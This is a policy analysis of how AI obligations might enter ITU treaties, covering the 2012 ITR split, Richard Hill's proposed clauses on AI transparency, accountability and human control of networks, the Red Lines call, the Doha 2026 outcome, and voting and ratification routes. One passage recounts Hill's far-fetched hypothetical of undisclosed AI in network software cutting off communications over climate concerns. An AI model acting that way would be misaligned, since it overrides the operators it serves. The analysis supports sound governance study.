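The United States lost very little by refusing to sign. It could keep to the 1988 ITRs, and American networks went on exchanging traffic with those of the signatories. A signatory that tried to punish American networks would have cut its own citizens off from services they used every day. The ITU arguably lost more. CircleID warned that it might have given up consensus, one of its main assets. In 2026 the Internet Society was still citing the "divisive 2012 split" as a reason not to hold another WCIT.

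A refusal by the leading power would do more damage to a treaty on frontier AI than it did to the 2012 treaty. The 89 signatories could still apply the 2012 articles to operators on their own territory. But a duty to register or halt large training runs has to reach the developer through the government of the country where it works. If that government stays out, the most important training runs will remain outside the system, whatever the other members sign.

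The 2012 Dubai conference is weaker evidence about whether the United States would refuse an AI treaty. The United States was defending existing internet arrangements that it preferred, and the main proposals came from other governments. An AI treaty that the United States wanted, or that it negotiated with China before bringing it to the ITU, would start from a different position. The 2012 text also offered the United States almost nothing it did not already have. A treaty would differ in this respect if it offered members something they could not get outside it, as the radio rules offer protection from interference.

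## What became of the proposal to write AI into the telecommunication treaty?

The one documented attempt to put AI clauses into the treaty got no further than an expert group, which could discuss the ITRs but not change them. Only a WCIT can revise the ITRs, and none has met since Dubai. Richard Hill, who wrote the legislative history of the 2012 version, proposed the clauses in 2023, and in January 2026 the group left them in an annex to its final report. The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha then had to decide what to do about the ITRs as a whole. As of early December 2026, the public does not know what it decided.

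### Two treaties and three expert groups

The 2012 text of the ITRs applies between two states if both have accepted it. If one has accepted only the 1988 text, that text applies between them. These rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

ITU members disagree about how much it matters that the treaty has two versions. According to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some saw no practical problem. Others wanted a single text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations, and thought the split hampered the treaty and damaged the ITU's image.

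Since 2016, members have referred the disagreement to expert groups. These groups are based on Resolution 146, which deals with reviewing the ITRs. The Plenipotentiary Conference revised the resolution in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The first group, under Fernando Borjón of Mexico, met four times in 2017 and 2018. The second, under Lwando Bbuku of Zambia, met six times between 2019 and 2022. The third, under Shahira Selim of Egypt, met six times between October 2023 and January 2026. Any member state or Sector Member could take part. After these sixteen meetings, members still had not agreed on whether to revise the treaty.

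The Council asked the third group to consider new trends that might affect the ITRs, evidence on whether operators used the treaty, and whether "high-level guiding principles" were still relevant. Members could not agree whether this allowed the group to review the treaty provision by provision. Some did so anyway, and Hill's AI clauses were part of that review.

### The three clauses

The group's first meeting, in October 2023, already had a version of the clauses before it. That December Hill (2023), in *Use of AI in International Telecommunication Services*, set out the case for adding them to Article 3 of the ITRs:

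- Transparency: states "shall endeavour to ensure" that people can tell when AI in the international telecommunication network has produced something, and that developers disclose its training data and architecture.
- Accountability: states "shall ensure" that whoever builds this AI is accountable for its outputs.
- Control: states "shall ensure" that no AI has "full autonomous control" of the network's critical systems or infrastructure.

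Hill submitted these papers in his own name, without a government co-sponsor. He pointed out that the ITU had studied machine learning in networks since 2018 and had already issued several voluntary standards on it. He also cited the EU's AI Act, which the EU's institutions had just agreed on. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and high-risk systems must meet requirements on training data, transparency and human oversight. Hill thought AI that could affect the safety of the international network would fall under those rules anyway, at least in Europe.

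Hill also made a more speculative argument. After the boardroom crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, he wrote that a dominant software company had in effect gained control of OpenAI. The software company's operating system also runs on computers in the telecommunication network. If it contained AI that operators didn't know about, he suggested, the AI might cut off communications because they contribute to global warming. The example is far-fetched, but it is reasonable to worry that an operator may not know what AI its suppliers have built into its equipment.

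In September 2024, *AI Treaty* (Hill, 2024) cited a new Council of Europe convention on AI as a precedent. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, had just opened the convention for signature. Hill argued that the transparency and accountability clauses were consistent with it, and that the 46 states evidently thought treaty rules on AI were appropriate. He did not claim that the clause on autonomous control was consistent with it. Even the transparency clause matches the convention only loosely, because the articles he quoted do not mention disclosing training data or model architectures. They require oversight, the identification of AI-generated content and, where appropriate, telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The precedent also helps Hill's opponents, because a government that already has an AI treaty elsewhere has less need of one at the ITU.

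### How far the clauses would reach

Governments would have all three duties, as they do elsewhere in the ITRs. "Shall ensure" obliges a government to get a result, while "shall endeavour to ensure" obliges it only to try. Hill used the weaker wording for disclosure, which would burden developers the most. A government could write to a developer, be refused, and reasonably claim that it had tried.

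The accountability clause uses a firm verb, but it does not specify to whom the developer must answer or what should happen after a harmful output. The developer may also be abroad. If a Kenyan operator uses an American model to manage its traffic, Kenya can set conditions for the operator but has little power over the developer.

The control clause is the clearest of the three and the easiest to imagine in a national telecommunication law. However, the word "full" makes it easy to satisfy, since an operator could let a model run almost everything and still comply by keeping one engineer on shift with the power to override it.

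The clauses' scope matters more than their verbs. They cover AI "used for the international telecommunication network", which puts them well within the ITU's mandate but leaves out most of what frontier developers do. The table compares the clauses with the four sample duties for frontier AI.

| Sample duty | Nearest clause | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registering large training runs | Disclosure of training data and architectures | A register, a size threshold, and any duty before the network uses the AI |
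| Reporting serious incidents | Accountability for outputs | A duty to tell other governments, and a deadline |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Disclosure, at a stretch | Access to the model itself and to the developer's safety measures |
| Halting training or deployment above a danger threshold | Limit on autonomous control | Any effect on training, or on uses outside the network |

The clauses could reach further than they seem to. If an operator put a general-purpose frontier model in charge of routing, the first clause, read literally, would call for disclosure of the whole model's training data and architecture, including the parts unrelated to telecommunications. Developers guard that information closely, and some would probably refuse to sell to network operators. The clause would then protect the network by keeping the most capable models out of it, but it would do nothing about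 those models anywhere else.

Hill's AI clauses were also part of a much larger package. In the same review, he proposed replacing the short 2012 article on security with nineteen commitments, including restraint in developing cyber weapons and a ban on requiring "backdoors" in mass-market technology. Governments that had fought in Dubai over a single paragraph on security were unlikely to welcome these commitments, though a state that liked the AI clauses could have supported them separately.

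### The Red Lines call comes to the ITU

In September 2025 more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples included bans on AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are human, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down once humans lose control of them.

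*Call for AI Red Lines* (Hill, 2025) presented the call to the expert group in October as support for binding treaty provisions. Hill maintained that his clauses were consistent with the call's examples, and nothing in them contradicts the call. Labelling AI output resembles the first ban, and human control of critical infrastructure has something in common with the last, but none of the clauses deals with self-replication. The call also covers building and deploying AI in general. A government could honour all three of Hill's clauses while a company on its territory built every system the signatories want to prohibit, as long as nobody used those systems to run the international network.

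The group discussed the paper at its last meeting, on 19 January 2026. According to ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), some members supported the paper and wanted the final report to mention its proposal. They argued that international networks increasingly used AI for routing, traffic management and service delivery, and that governing AI had cross-border implications that belonged in a discussion of the ITRs. Others thought the substance was outside the group's terms of reference, which were to review the ITRs, and pointed out that the call never mentions them. The group "noted" the contribution and moved on.

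The group noted all six contributions it discussed that day, including those from the United States and from eight European governments, so the word "noted" is weak evidence of what it thought of any one of them. Members also raised the objection about terms of reference on matters other than AI. Some made it against Paraguay's request to add the Dubai resolutions to an ITU coordination table, and others against an American request for an estimate of what the group had cost.

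The objectors were right about the call, which is a general appeal to governments with no particular connection to telecommunications. Their case was weaker if they also meant to exclude the clauses, because the Council had told the group it could consider emerging issues that might affect the ITRs, and AI that routes international traffic is surely one.

The proposal's supporters got very little into the final text. The group listed Hill's paper among the documents it received. Its summary of members' views lists "Artificial Intelligence" among nearly twenty emerging issues, along with taxation, spam and falling revenue from voice calls. The annex includes the proposed clauses as Hill's individual statement but does not mention the Red Lines call.

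### What the group told the Council

The final report went to the ITU Council's 2026 session, which opened in late April. The group attributed most positions to "some members", so readers often cannot tell who held them or how many agreed.

Members who wanted treaty rules on new technology argued that the ITRs should keep up with a changing industry and address the difficulties of developing countries. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of Russia and other former Soviet states, made this argument most fully. In its view, some countries were abandoning the effort at the ITU while writing new technology treaties open only to themselves, which left developing countries that had no such group with nothing.

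Opponents saw a "fundamental incompatibility" between an inflexible treaty and a fast-moving, competitive market. Some members added that even if governments wanted treaty rules on emerging technologies, those rules would not necessarily belong in the ITRs.

The objection about inflexibility is serious for AI. The last revision of the ITRs came 24 years after the previous one, and a technical threshold written into the text today could be useless within two years. The objection has less force against a general principle, such as keeping humans in control of critical networks, which can remain valid when the models change. The RCC's complaint about exclusion is also fair, but the developing countries it refers to would gain little from an AI treaty that the countries with the leading developers declined to join.

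The group also had to consider whether anyone still used the ITRs, and surveys of operators conflicted. Members from one region found no examples of use and no problems caused by having two versions of the treaty. Members from another region reported that some operators there cited the treaty in commercial contracts and others applied it indirectly. The list of contributions suggests that the first survey was European and the second came from the RCC.

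Both surveys may well be accurate, since operators in the two regions do business differently. Hill took a third position, arguing that most operators never cite the ITRs but depend on a provision that lets them make their own special arrangements, including those under which internet traffic travels. In a statement attached to the January report, he also quoted the United States as telling the ITU in March 2008 that its carriers regularly referred to the ITRs and that removing them could cause "unnecessary uncertainty and confusion". This is evidence against the claim that the treaty never mattered, but it is weaker evidence about today because the quotation is 18 years old.

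The surveys resolve less about AI rules than either side hoped, because they dealt largely with contracts between operators. Hill's clauses would bind governments, which can enforce a rule that no commercial contract mentions. Still, a treaty that many operators ignore is a poor starting point for AI rules, because few companies have a stake in keeping it in force.

The group set out four possible ways forward that some members had suggested:

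1. Suspend discussions on the ITRs, since there is no consensus on how to proceed.
2. Suspend them until there is a consensus.
3. Convene another expert group to look for one.
4. Convene a WCIT to revise, streamline or, if appropriate, abrogate the ITRs.

It recorded no consensus on any of the options. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) gave a more positive account, describing the options as "recommendations" and leaving out the first, the only one that would have ended the discussion outright.

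### From the Council to Doha

The debate then shifted from the treaty's content to whether to hold a conference. In April, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa's *Review and Revision of the ITRs in Response to New Trends* (2026) asked the ITU Council to recommend that the Plenipotentiary Conference convene a WCIT. The three governments were concerned that members were still divided, and argued that a conference would let members "call a truce" and decide the treaty's future. They also wanted the expert group to continue.

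Their paper does not mention AI. It refers only to new trends and emerging issues, and it is mainly about provisions that were no longer useful. Slides from the African Telecommunications Union, ATU (2026), list AI and the ITRs as separate items among twelve priority areas for Doha. African support for a WCIT is therefore not necessarily support for Hill's clauses, or for any AI rule in the ITRs.

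The RCC wanted a WCIT too, and suggested that the host of the ITU's 2028 standardization assembly could invite governments to hold the conference there. It argued that the parties interested in revising the treaty had a right to do so, and that the others could keep the 1988 text. This would be lawful, but it would mean accepting the division of 2012 as permanent. A 2028 conference would also come too late for the Red Lines signatories, whose deadline was the end of 2026.

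In June, European Union ministers rejected both a WCIT and any "substantive revision" of the ITRs in the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They backed the ITU's work on AI with other UN agencies, within its mandate, and gave the AI for Good summits as an example. The Internet Society opposed a WCIT partly because it would create an opening for treaty-level rules on matters that it thought other bodies handled better. Someone who wants binding AI rules would want a WCIT because of that opening.

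On 7 November, two days before the Doha conference began, a group of African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The deadline for contributions had passed on 19 October, but the conference can accept late ones. The amendment concerned how the ITU reviews the ITRs, so adopting it would not have changed the treaty. Some governments proposed reopening treaty negotiations, and others proposed ending the review.

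Russia, the most powerful supporter of a WCIT, failed to win senior ITU posts on 16 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). This is only weak evidence about Resolution 146, because the African governments had their own reasons for wanting a conference and could have found a majority for one without supporting Russia's candidates.

The Doha conference ended on 27 November, and 158 states signed its Final Acts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported the next day that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had resolved the dispute over Resolution 146. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts online on the day the conference closed, but only authorised users can open them. A decision to hold the first WCIT since Dubai would have been major news, so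 the lack of an explanation makes it somewhat more likely that members chose another expert group, a suspension or some other compromise. This is a guess that the published text could prove wrong.

A decision to hold a WCIT would not have put Hill's clauses on its agenda unless a government submitted them as its own proposal. That government would also have had to rewrite the clauses to cover frontier AI, because their existing wording covers only the telecommunication network.

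## How are ITU treaty texts adopted, and can a state opt out?

An ITU conference adopts a treaty text, and each state then decides whether to accept it, so a conference cannot impose the text on a government that refuses. But the rules for accepting differ between the treaties. A government that signs a revision of the Radio Regulations or the ITRs and then does nothing will eventually be bound by it.

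### From proposal to agreed text

Only member states can put proposals to a treaty conference; No. 44 of ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* bars staff, elected officials and observers from doing so. (Delegates cite ITU legal texts by paragraph number.) Governments should send their proposals at least four months before the conference opens, but the Secretary-General also circulates late ones. Amendments to the Constitution or the Convention must arrive at least eight months ahead. For the Doha conference, which opened on 9 November 2026, that deadline was 9 March. Delegations could still suggest changes to an amendment that had met the deadline, even during the conference.

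Much of the bargaining happens before the conference, in regional organisations such as the African Telecommunications Union and the RCC, whose members agree on a text and file it as a common proposal. The conference can discuss any proposal that one other delegation supports (No. 90), so a state can get a hearing without its region but needs regional support to get votes. The regions also talk to one another. MEA Tech Watch's *Qatar showcases its readiness for the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) announced an informal meeting of all the regional groups for 30 April, more than six months before the Doha conference.

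At the conference, the plenary of all delegations assigns proposals to committees, which may set up smaller working groups. According to ITU's 2012 explainer *What's the difference between types of texts?*, drafters put square brackets around disputed wording and remove them once they agree. An editorial committee then polishes the language without changing the meaning. The plenary reads each text twice, first as a "blue" document and then as a "pink" one. Delegations can object at either reading, and the text is final after the second.

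Delegations often trade concessions to remove the brackets. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, two draft resolutions reached the plenary with wording still in dispute. ITU's *Minutes of the Seventeenth Plenary Meeting* (2022) records that delegations deleted the wording in exchange for an instruction in the minutes that the Council schedule a policy forum in 2026. At the same sitting, all the regions jointly proposed a revision of Resolution 146, on reviewing the ITRs. The plenary approved it at both readings together and in English only, although Jordan had asked whether that was appropriate.

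### When delegations vote

If talks fail, the conference can vote. Each member has one vote (Article 3 of the Constitution, No. 27) but can lose it over unpaid dues (No. 169) or a failure to ratify (No. 210). In 2012, 17 of the 193 members could not vote, according to ITU.

A plenary decision is valid only if more than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights are present or represented (No. 93 of the General Rules). An ordinary majority is more than half of the delegations voting yes or no. Abstentions don't count, and a tie defeats the proposal (Nos. 115–117). If abstentions exceed half of all the votes cast, the conference postpones the matter to a later meeting and ignores abstentions at that meeting (No. 121). Delegations vote by show of hands unless at least two ask for a roll call or at least five ask for a secret ballot.

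A delegation can also seek an immediate vote by moving to close the debate, which No. 107 allows at any time. The chair hears one speaker in favour and two against, and if the motion passes, immediately calls a vote on the point under discussion. Iran used such a motion in Dubai in 2012. A government that thinks a subject lies outside the ITU's mandate can challenge the conference's competence, and the conference must settle that question before it votes on the substance (No. 113). But this too is decided by an ordinary majority, so the challenge succeeds only with majority support.

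Amending the founding treaties is harder. Article 55 of the Constitution and Article 42 of the Convention set the threshold as a share of the accredited delegations with voting rights, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The table applies the rules to a conference of 179 delegations, the number of states in Doha, and assumes all of them can vote.

| | Constitution | Convention | Radio Regulations and ITRs |
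|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for proposals | Eight months before | Eight months before | Four months before, but late ones still circulate |
| Majority | Two-thirds of accredited delegations | More than half of accredited delegations | More than half of those voting yes or no |
| Votes needed out of 179 | 120 | 90 | 46, if a bare quorum attends and nobody abstains |
| Effect of silence afterwards | The state is not bound | The state is not bound | A signatory is bound after 36 months |

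A World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC) or a World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) can revise a binding treaty with far fewer votes than the Plenipotentiary Conference needs to amend the Constitution.

### Signing the Final Acts

Once the plenary has approved the last text at second reading, governments have little time to record their objections. ITU's *Final Days of the Conference* (2022), a guide for delegates in Bucharest, described a four-hour period for depositing declarations and reservations. The plenary would then take note of these without debate and allow two more hours for replies. At the conference, the chair allowed only three hours for the initial declarations and reservations, until 7.40 p.m., and scheduled the next plenary for 8.30 the next morning.

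At the signing ceremony the secretary calls the states in French alphabetical order, and a delegate from each brings a signed sheet to the podium. The secretary then reads out the names of the states that have not signed and calls them again.

According to CircleID, 158 of the 179 states attending in Doha, or 88 percent, signed the Final Acts. Another 15 members did not attend. The 21 that attended without signing were not necessarily opponents, since a delegation may lack the formal powers to sign or may have left before the signing. At the 2012 conference in Dubai, where several governments publicly refused to sign, 62 percent of attending states signed.

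Signing at a Plenipotentiary Conference does not ratify anything, and there may be nothing to ratify. There was nothing to ratify after Bucharest, as the United States pointed out in a declaration printed in the Final Acts (ITU, 2022), because the delegations had signed only decisions and resolutions. If the same is true of Doha, the 158 signatures show broad support for the ITU's work programme but create no new treaty duties.

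### What silence means

An amendment to the Constitution takes effect on a date the conference chooses, and only between states that have ratified it by then (No. 229). For example, the 2006 amendments took effect on 1 January 2008 between the members that had deposited their ratifications, according to the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad (2008), and a government that did nothing was not bound by them. A state must accept all of a conference's amendments or none of them.

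Article 54 of the Constitution reverses this for signatories of a revision of the Radio Regulations or the ITRs:

1. The revision enters into force on the date given in its text, for the states that have notified the Secretary-General of their consent (No. 216A).
2. From that date it also applies provisionally to any state that signed it and has not yet given its consent, unless the state opposed this when signing (No. 217D).
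3. Provisional application continues until the state announces its decision (No. 218).
4. If the state announces nothing within 36 months of the entry into force, the Constitution treats it as having consented (No. 221A).

Most of the current Radio Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025. A government that signed them and has sent no notification by the start of 2028 will therefore be bound by those provisions as if it had ratified them. The rule probably exists because neighbouring countries need to work from the same frequency table, and some parliaments take years to approve a treaty.

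The simplest way for a government to stay out of a revision is not to sign it. A government that signs can still stay out by opposing provisional application when signing, or by sending the Secretary-General a refusal within the 36 months. If it objects only to part of the revision, it can attach a reservation at signature, which continues to apply during provisional application and after deemed consent (No. 221B).

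The text is less clear about a state that neither signs nor sends a refusal. No. 221A refers to any "Member State", but the decision it mentions, under No. 218, concerns states that are applying the revision provisionally. If No. 221A covers only those states, silence would not bind a state that never signed or a signatory that opposed provisional application, although a careful government would still send a written refusal.

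The history of the ITRs supports this reading. For the 2012 version, the 36 months ran out at the start of 2018. If silence counted as consent for every state, the 55 that did not sign in Dubai would have been bound by then unless they had sent refusals. Yet members were still arguing in 2026 about how to deal with two versions, and nobody seems to have treated the split as having ended in 2018. This is not conclusive, since some of the 55 may have sent refusals.

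A signatory to the ITRs that fails to reply can be bound without any vote in its parliament. ITU was therefore too reassuring when it said in its 2012 explainer that no country could be forced to apply the ITRs because each one has to ratify the treaty.

Some governments reject deemed consent altogether. When Colombia signed the Bucharest Final Acts, it declared that it did not accept "any presumed or tacit consent" and that its constitution did not allow it to apply those texts, or the ITU's other instruments, provisionally. Finland took a milder position in Dubai, declaring that provisional or definitive application under Article 54 would extend only as far as Finnish law authorised (ITU, 2012). It did not sign the new ITRs.

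Colombia's position is legally awkward because Article 54 is part of the Constitution, which also binds Colombia. In practice, Colombia could get much of what it wants by repeating its statement whenever it signs a revision of the Regulations, since No. 217D allows a signatory to oppose provisional application.

### Reservations and protective declarations

A government that wants most of a treaty but not all of it can make a reservation. For the Radio Regulations and the ITRs, it must do so when signing and maintain the reservation when it notifies its consent. Article 32B of the Convention allows more time for amendments to the Constitution and the Convention. If a state reserves its right during the conference to make reservations, it can make them until it deposits its ratification. Many delegations therefore include a standard statement reserving this right, whether or not they have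 a particular objection.

A reservation also has a disadvantage for the state that makes it. Under the Final Acts of the 2023 radio conference, reproduced in Tractatenblad (2024), if a state makes a reservation on a provision, other states don't have to observe that provision in their relations with it. A government that exempts itself from a rule protecting a frequency band therefore can't insist that its neighbours follow the rule for its benefit. This discourages reservations to rules under which states protect one another, such as those on interference. It would discourage them much less where a government's duty was mainly to control its own companies.

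The Bucharest Final Acts contain 89 declarations, some of them joint. In its single-paragraph declaration, China reserved the right to take any action it thinks necessary if another member breaks the Constitution or Convention, or if other countries' declarations harm its interests. Japan and South Korea used almost the same wording. Protective declarations like these preserve a government's freedom to respond to other members' conduct, without rejecting any particular provision.

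The United States made two declarations of its own and joined several others. In the first, it noted the lack of treaty amendments, recalled its declarations and reservations from earlier conferences, and stated that signing did not affect them. It also rejected the use of "State of Palestine" in a resolution. In the second, a set of replies, it reserved the right to take whatever measures it might need to protect its interests, defended its radio operations at Guantánamo Bay against a Cuban declaration, and rejected Russia's claim that the ITU had discriminated against Russian candidates.

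Russia went much further than China or the United States. It reserved the right not to comply with any provision of the Final Acts that infringed its sovereignty and territorial integrity "under its laws" or that characterised its actions in a way that exceeded the ITU's mandate. Russia had just declared four occupied regions of Ukraine to be Russian, so the phrase "under its laws" let it decide where the exemption applied. Russia also declared that it was not bound by a Council resolution on helping Ukraine rebuild its telecommunications. The United States, Britain and New Zealand filed counter-declarations.

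Governments file counter-declarations so that their silence is not taken as agreement, and these can prolong a dispute for decades. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereign rights over the parts of the geostationary orbit above them. In 2022 Colombia reaffirmed some of its old reservations, and 38 states again put on record that they did not recognise any such claims. Argentina and Britain also exchanged declarations about the Falkland Islands.

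Most of these declarations probably change little in law, because a promise to protect one's interests if others break the rules adds hardly anything to the remedies states already have. Russia's is different because it claims a right not to comply. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prohibits reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and a general right to ignore provisions that conflict with national law would be hard to defend under that test. The question hardly mattered in Bucharest because there was no treaty text to opt out of. If a government attached the same clause to a real treaty revision, other states could object, but the plenary would only take note of the clause.

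### Consensus and the power to block

ITU members rarely vote on texts. ITU has called it "the tradition and practice" to reach almost all decisions by consensus, and it noted in 2012 that no roll-call vote had ever taken place. Elections are an exception because the rules require a secret ballot. But consensus is only a custom, and members have set it aside when they cared enough about the result.

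In June 2025 the Council had to choose a host for the 2027 radio conference. China offered Shanghai and money to help the least developed countries attend, while the United States proposed hosting the conference itself or holding it in Geneva. Access Partnership (2025), a consultancy, reported that the Council voted for Shanghai and that the United States, Italy and Canada challenged the decision. Shanghai remains the proposed venue, so the American objection has mainly caused delay.

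Russia could not stop the ITU from acting on Ukraine either. In 2022 the Council adopted a resolution on rebuilding Ukraine's telecommunications, and 44 states praised the ITU's support in a joint declaration in Bucharest. The Bucharest Final Acts do not record how the Council's members divided over the resolution. Russia also complained that two ITU conferences had wrongly refused its candidates for posts in study groups and advisory groups. The United States replied that the members had simply not accepted the candidates.

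At Bucharest, consensus also allowed a regional group with no great power in it to block wording that many other members wanted. Many delegations, including the United States, Canada and Britain, wanted the resolution on the digital divide to name women, girls, people with disabilities and other groups. Several Arab states objected that a list would leave others out, and the conference dropped the wording. The minutes record regrets from many countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Sweden, Thailand and Vanuatu.

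Consensus therefore lets any sizeable group block a text by holding out. Large powers have more blocking power, mainly because other states want them in the treaty. The fear of losing a major country is a good reason to water down a text, as delegates did with much of the 2012 ITRs. Large contributors have limited financial leverage because, in normal circumstances, a state paying three units or more can't cut its contribution by more than 15 percent from one period to the next (No. 165). A unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year in 2024–2027. To apply more pressure, a government can stop paying and eventually lose its vote, or leave the ITU on a year's notice (Article 57).

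None of this lets a state veto the text. A majority that is willing to vote can adopt a revision of the Regulations against the wishes of the United States, Russia or China. But it can't make them accept the revision, because Articles 54 and 55 let each state decide whether to take on new obligations. Malta has the same right as the United States, although its refusal would do a treaty far less damage.

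## By which legal routes could an AI obligation enter?

Registering large training runs is the easiest of the four sample duties to put into treaty language. Suppose each government had to enter every training run on its territory that will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (an illustrative threshold) in an international register before the run starts. Governments could write this duty into the ITU's own treaties in four ways, or put it in a separate treaty that gives the ITU a role.

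The table assumes that all 179 delegations that attended the Doha conference can vote and do so. The dates assume that a new text would take about as long to come into force as earlier texts of the same kind.

| Route | What must change | Votes needed | Earliest effect | Who is bound | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution | Articles 1 and 6, plus the duty itself | 120 | About January 2032 | States that ratify | The vote, then ratification |
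| Third set of Administrative Regulations | The same articles, plus 4 and 54 and a new conference | 120, then 90 | About 2034 | States that consent, including signatories by silence | The first vote |
| Revise the ITRs | The ITRs, but the Constitution limits what they can cover | 90 | Early 2031 or about 2033 | As above | Calling a WCIT; the mandate |
| Revise the Radio Regulations | The rules on satellite filings | 90 | About 2032 | As above | It reaches only computing in orbit |
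| Separate treaty | No ITU text, but the ITU must accept its role | None for the duty, 90 for the role | No fixed date; ITU role from late 2030 | States that join | The countries with the leading developers |

The number of delegations attending may differ from the number that can vote. In the Doha election for Secretary-General, members cast 173 votes, 164 of them for Bogdan-Martin (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). If only 173 delegations had voting rights, the two thresholds would fall to 116 and 87, which changes little.

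The 2012 Dubai conference gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to reach the 120 votes needed for a constitutional amendment. The 89 states that signed the new International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) would be 31 votes short, and one short of even a simple majority. Only 60 delegations need to withhold their votes to block an amendment, and 55 states declined to sign in Dubai. Governments may divide differently on AI.

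### Amending the Constitution

The amendment would need to extend Articles 1 and 6 to AI and its developers and add an article containing the duty. It would probably also need an article requiring the secretariat to keep the register. Members could leave the details to the Convention, which they can amend with 90 votes.

The next ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference will be in India in 2030, according to Prokerala's *India set to host prestigious 'ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2030'*. If it opens in November, proposed amendments must arrive by March. The 2006 conference adopted its amendments in late November, and they took effect 13 months later. The same interval would put the duty in force around January 2032.

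The conference could choose an earlier date, but the amendment would then bind only the few states that had ratified by then. Ratification can be slow. The UK Government (2016) published the 2006 amending instrument eight years after it had taken effect for other members. In the United States, ratification would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

A faster option is an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference with a restricted agenda, which Article 8 of the ITU Constitution allows. The previous conference can order one, two-thirds of the member states can individually request one, or the Council can propose one with the approval of the same share. Unless the Doha conference orders one, 130 of the 194 member states would have to back the meeting, more than it would take to pass the amendment at a conference of 179 states. If the 130th request arrived in mid-2027,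 the conference could open in early 2028 at the soonest, because it requires eight months' notice. There is a precedent in the additional conference of 1992, where members adopted the present Constitution, but the Constitution then took 18 months to come into force.

Little in the Doha results suggests that 130 governments want to act that quickly. The AI priorities Gibson lists are secure and interoperable use, standards, best practices and help for developing countries.

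### A third set of Regulations

Article 4 names two sets of Administrative Regulations, so adding a third would first require a constitutional amendment and the same 120 votes. It would also take more drafting, because Article 54 refers only to revisions by the radio conference and the WCIT and would need changes, and members would have to create a conference with the power to adopt AI regulations.

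That conference could not realistically adopt anything until its legal basis was in force, in about 2032. If it met within a year and its text took effect a year later, the duty would start in about 2034.

In return, members could make later changes more easily. An ordinary majority could revise the threshold, and the revision could apply to signatories before they ratified it. If the threshold were in the Constitution, each change would need another two-thirds vote and another round of ratifications. This route is politically weak because governments would have to approve a rulebook in 2030 before anyone had written it. Each could still reject the finished rulebook, but many would probably prefer not to start the process.

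### A new WCIT

Revising the ITRs takes at most 90 votes but has a much weaker legal basis, because a WCIT cannot go beyond the ITU's mandate. The conference could validly adopt a narrower duty, such as requiring governments to register the AI models their operators use to run international networks. If a majority adopted the full duty anyway, opponents would probably refuse to sign.

The date an AI obligation could take effect through the ITRs depends on what the Doha conference decided about them, which is not yet public. If it called a WCIT for 2028, as the RCC wanted, the new text could take effect in early 2031, since the Dubai text took two years to do so. If the decision comes only in 2030, the WCIT could meet in 2031 at the earliest, and the obligation would begin in about 2033. Even that may be optimistic, since the 2006 Plenipotentiary Conference called the Dubai meeting six years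 ahead. States that refused the new text would keep their old one, so the ITU could end up with three versions of the ITRs in use.

### The radio conference

The radio conference scheduled for the end of 2027 (ITU, 2026) is the only treaty conference certain to be on the calendar before 2030, but it is of little use for AI. Under Article 13, it can deal only with questions that are within its competence and related to its agenda, which the Council settles about two years ahead under the Convention. Adding a late item on AI would require most members to agree. The following conference is due in 2030 or 2031, and since the last revision took about a year to enter into force, a new rule could apply from about 2032.

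Such a conference could perhaps add the satellites' computing capacity to the information governments file about a satellite network. This would register only hardware in orbit, not training runs. A developer that trains its models on the ground, over fibre, would be unaffected because it has no satellite network to file. Governments would also have to explain why a treaty on radio should cover computing capacity, which would be difficult if nearly all the data travelled by laser.

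### Four-year conferences and frontier models

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven weeks after the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference closed. The next ordinary opportunity to amend the Constitution in response was in Doha four years later, by which time several generations of models had been released.

This delay would matter most for a threshold measured in computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At a fourfold rate, a threshold that a government proposed in March 2030 to catch only the largest runs would be about 13 times too low by January 2032. A correction at the 2034 conference would take effect around 2036, after growth by another factor of 256. If computation only doubled each year, the two factors would be about 3.6 and 16, which are still large for a legal definition.

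A threshold that is too low has some benefit, because better training methods let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. But it could also fill the register with routine runs and make the few that matter hard to find.

A better design would put the duty to disclose AI projects in the treaty and the numerical threshold that triggers it in an annex that a smaller body could revise every year. The ITU has a modest precedent in the Radio Regulations Board, which approves technical criteria for registering frequencies and refers unresolved disagreements to the next radio conference. Governments would be giving an AI board more power, since the threshold would determine which of their companies' projects they had to disclose.

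### A separate treaty

Outside the ITU, governments can agree on almost anything, with the partners and conditions for entry into force they choose. Article 42 of the ITU Constitution offers a middle option. It lets members make special arrangements among themselves, and the Secretary-General may act as depositary, keeping the signed text and recording ratifications. But Article 42 covers only telecommunication matters, so a treaty on training runs would fit badly there, and it would be valid without Article 42.

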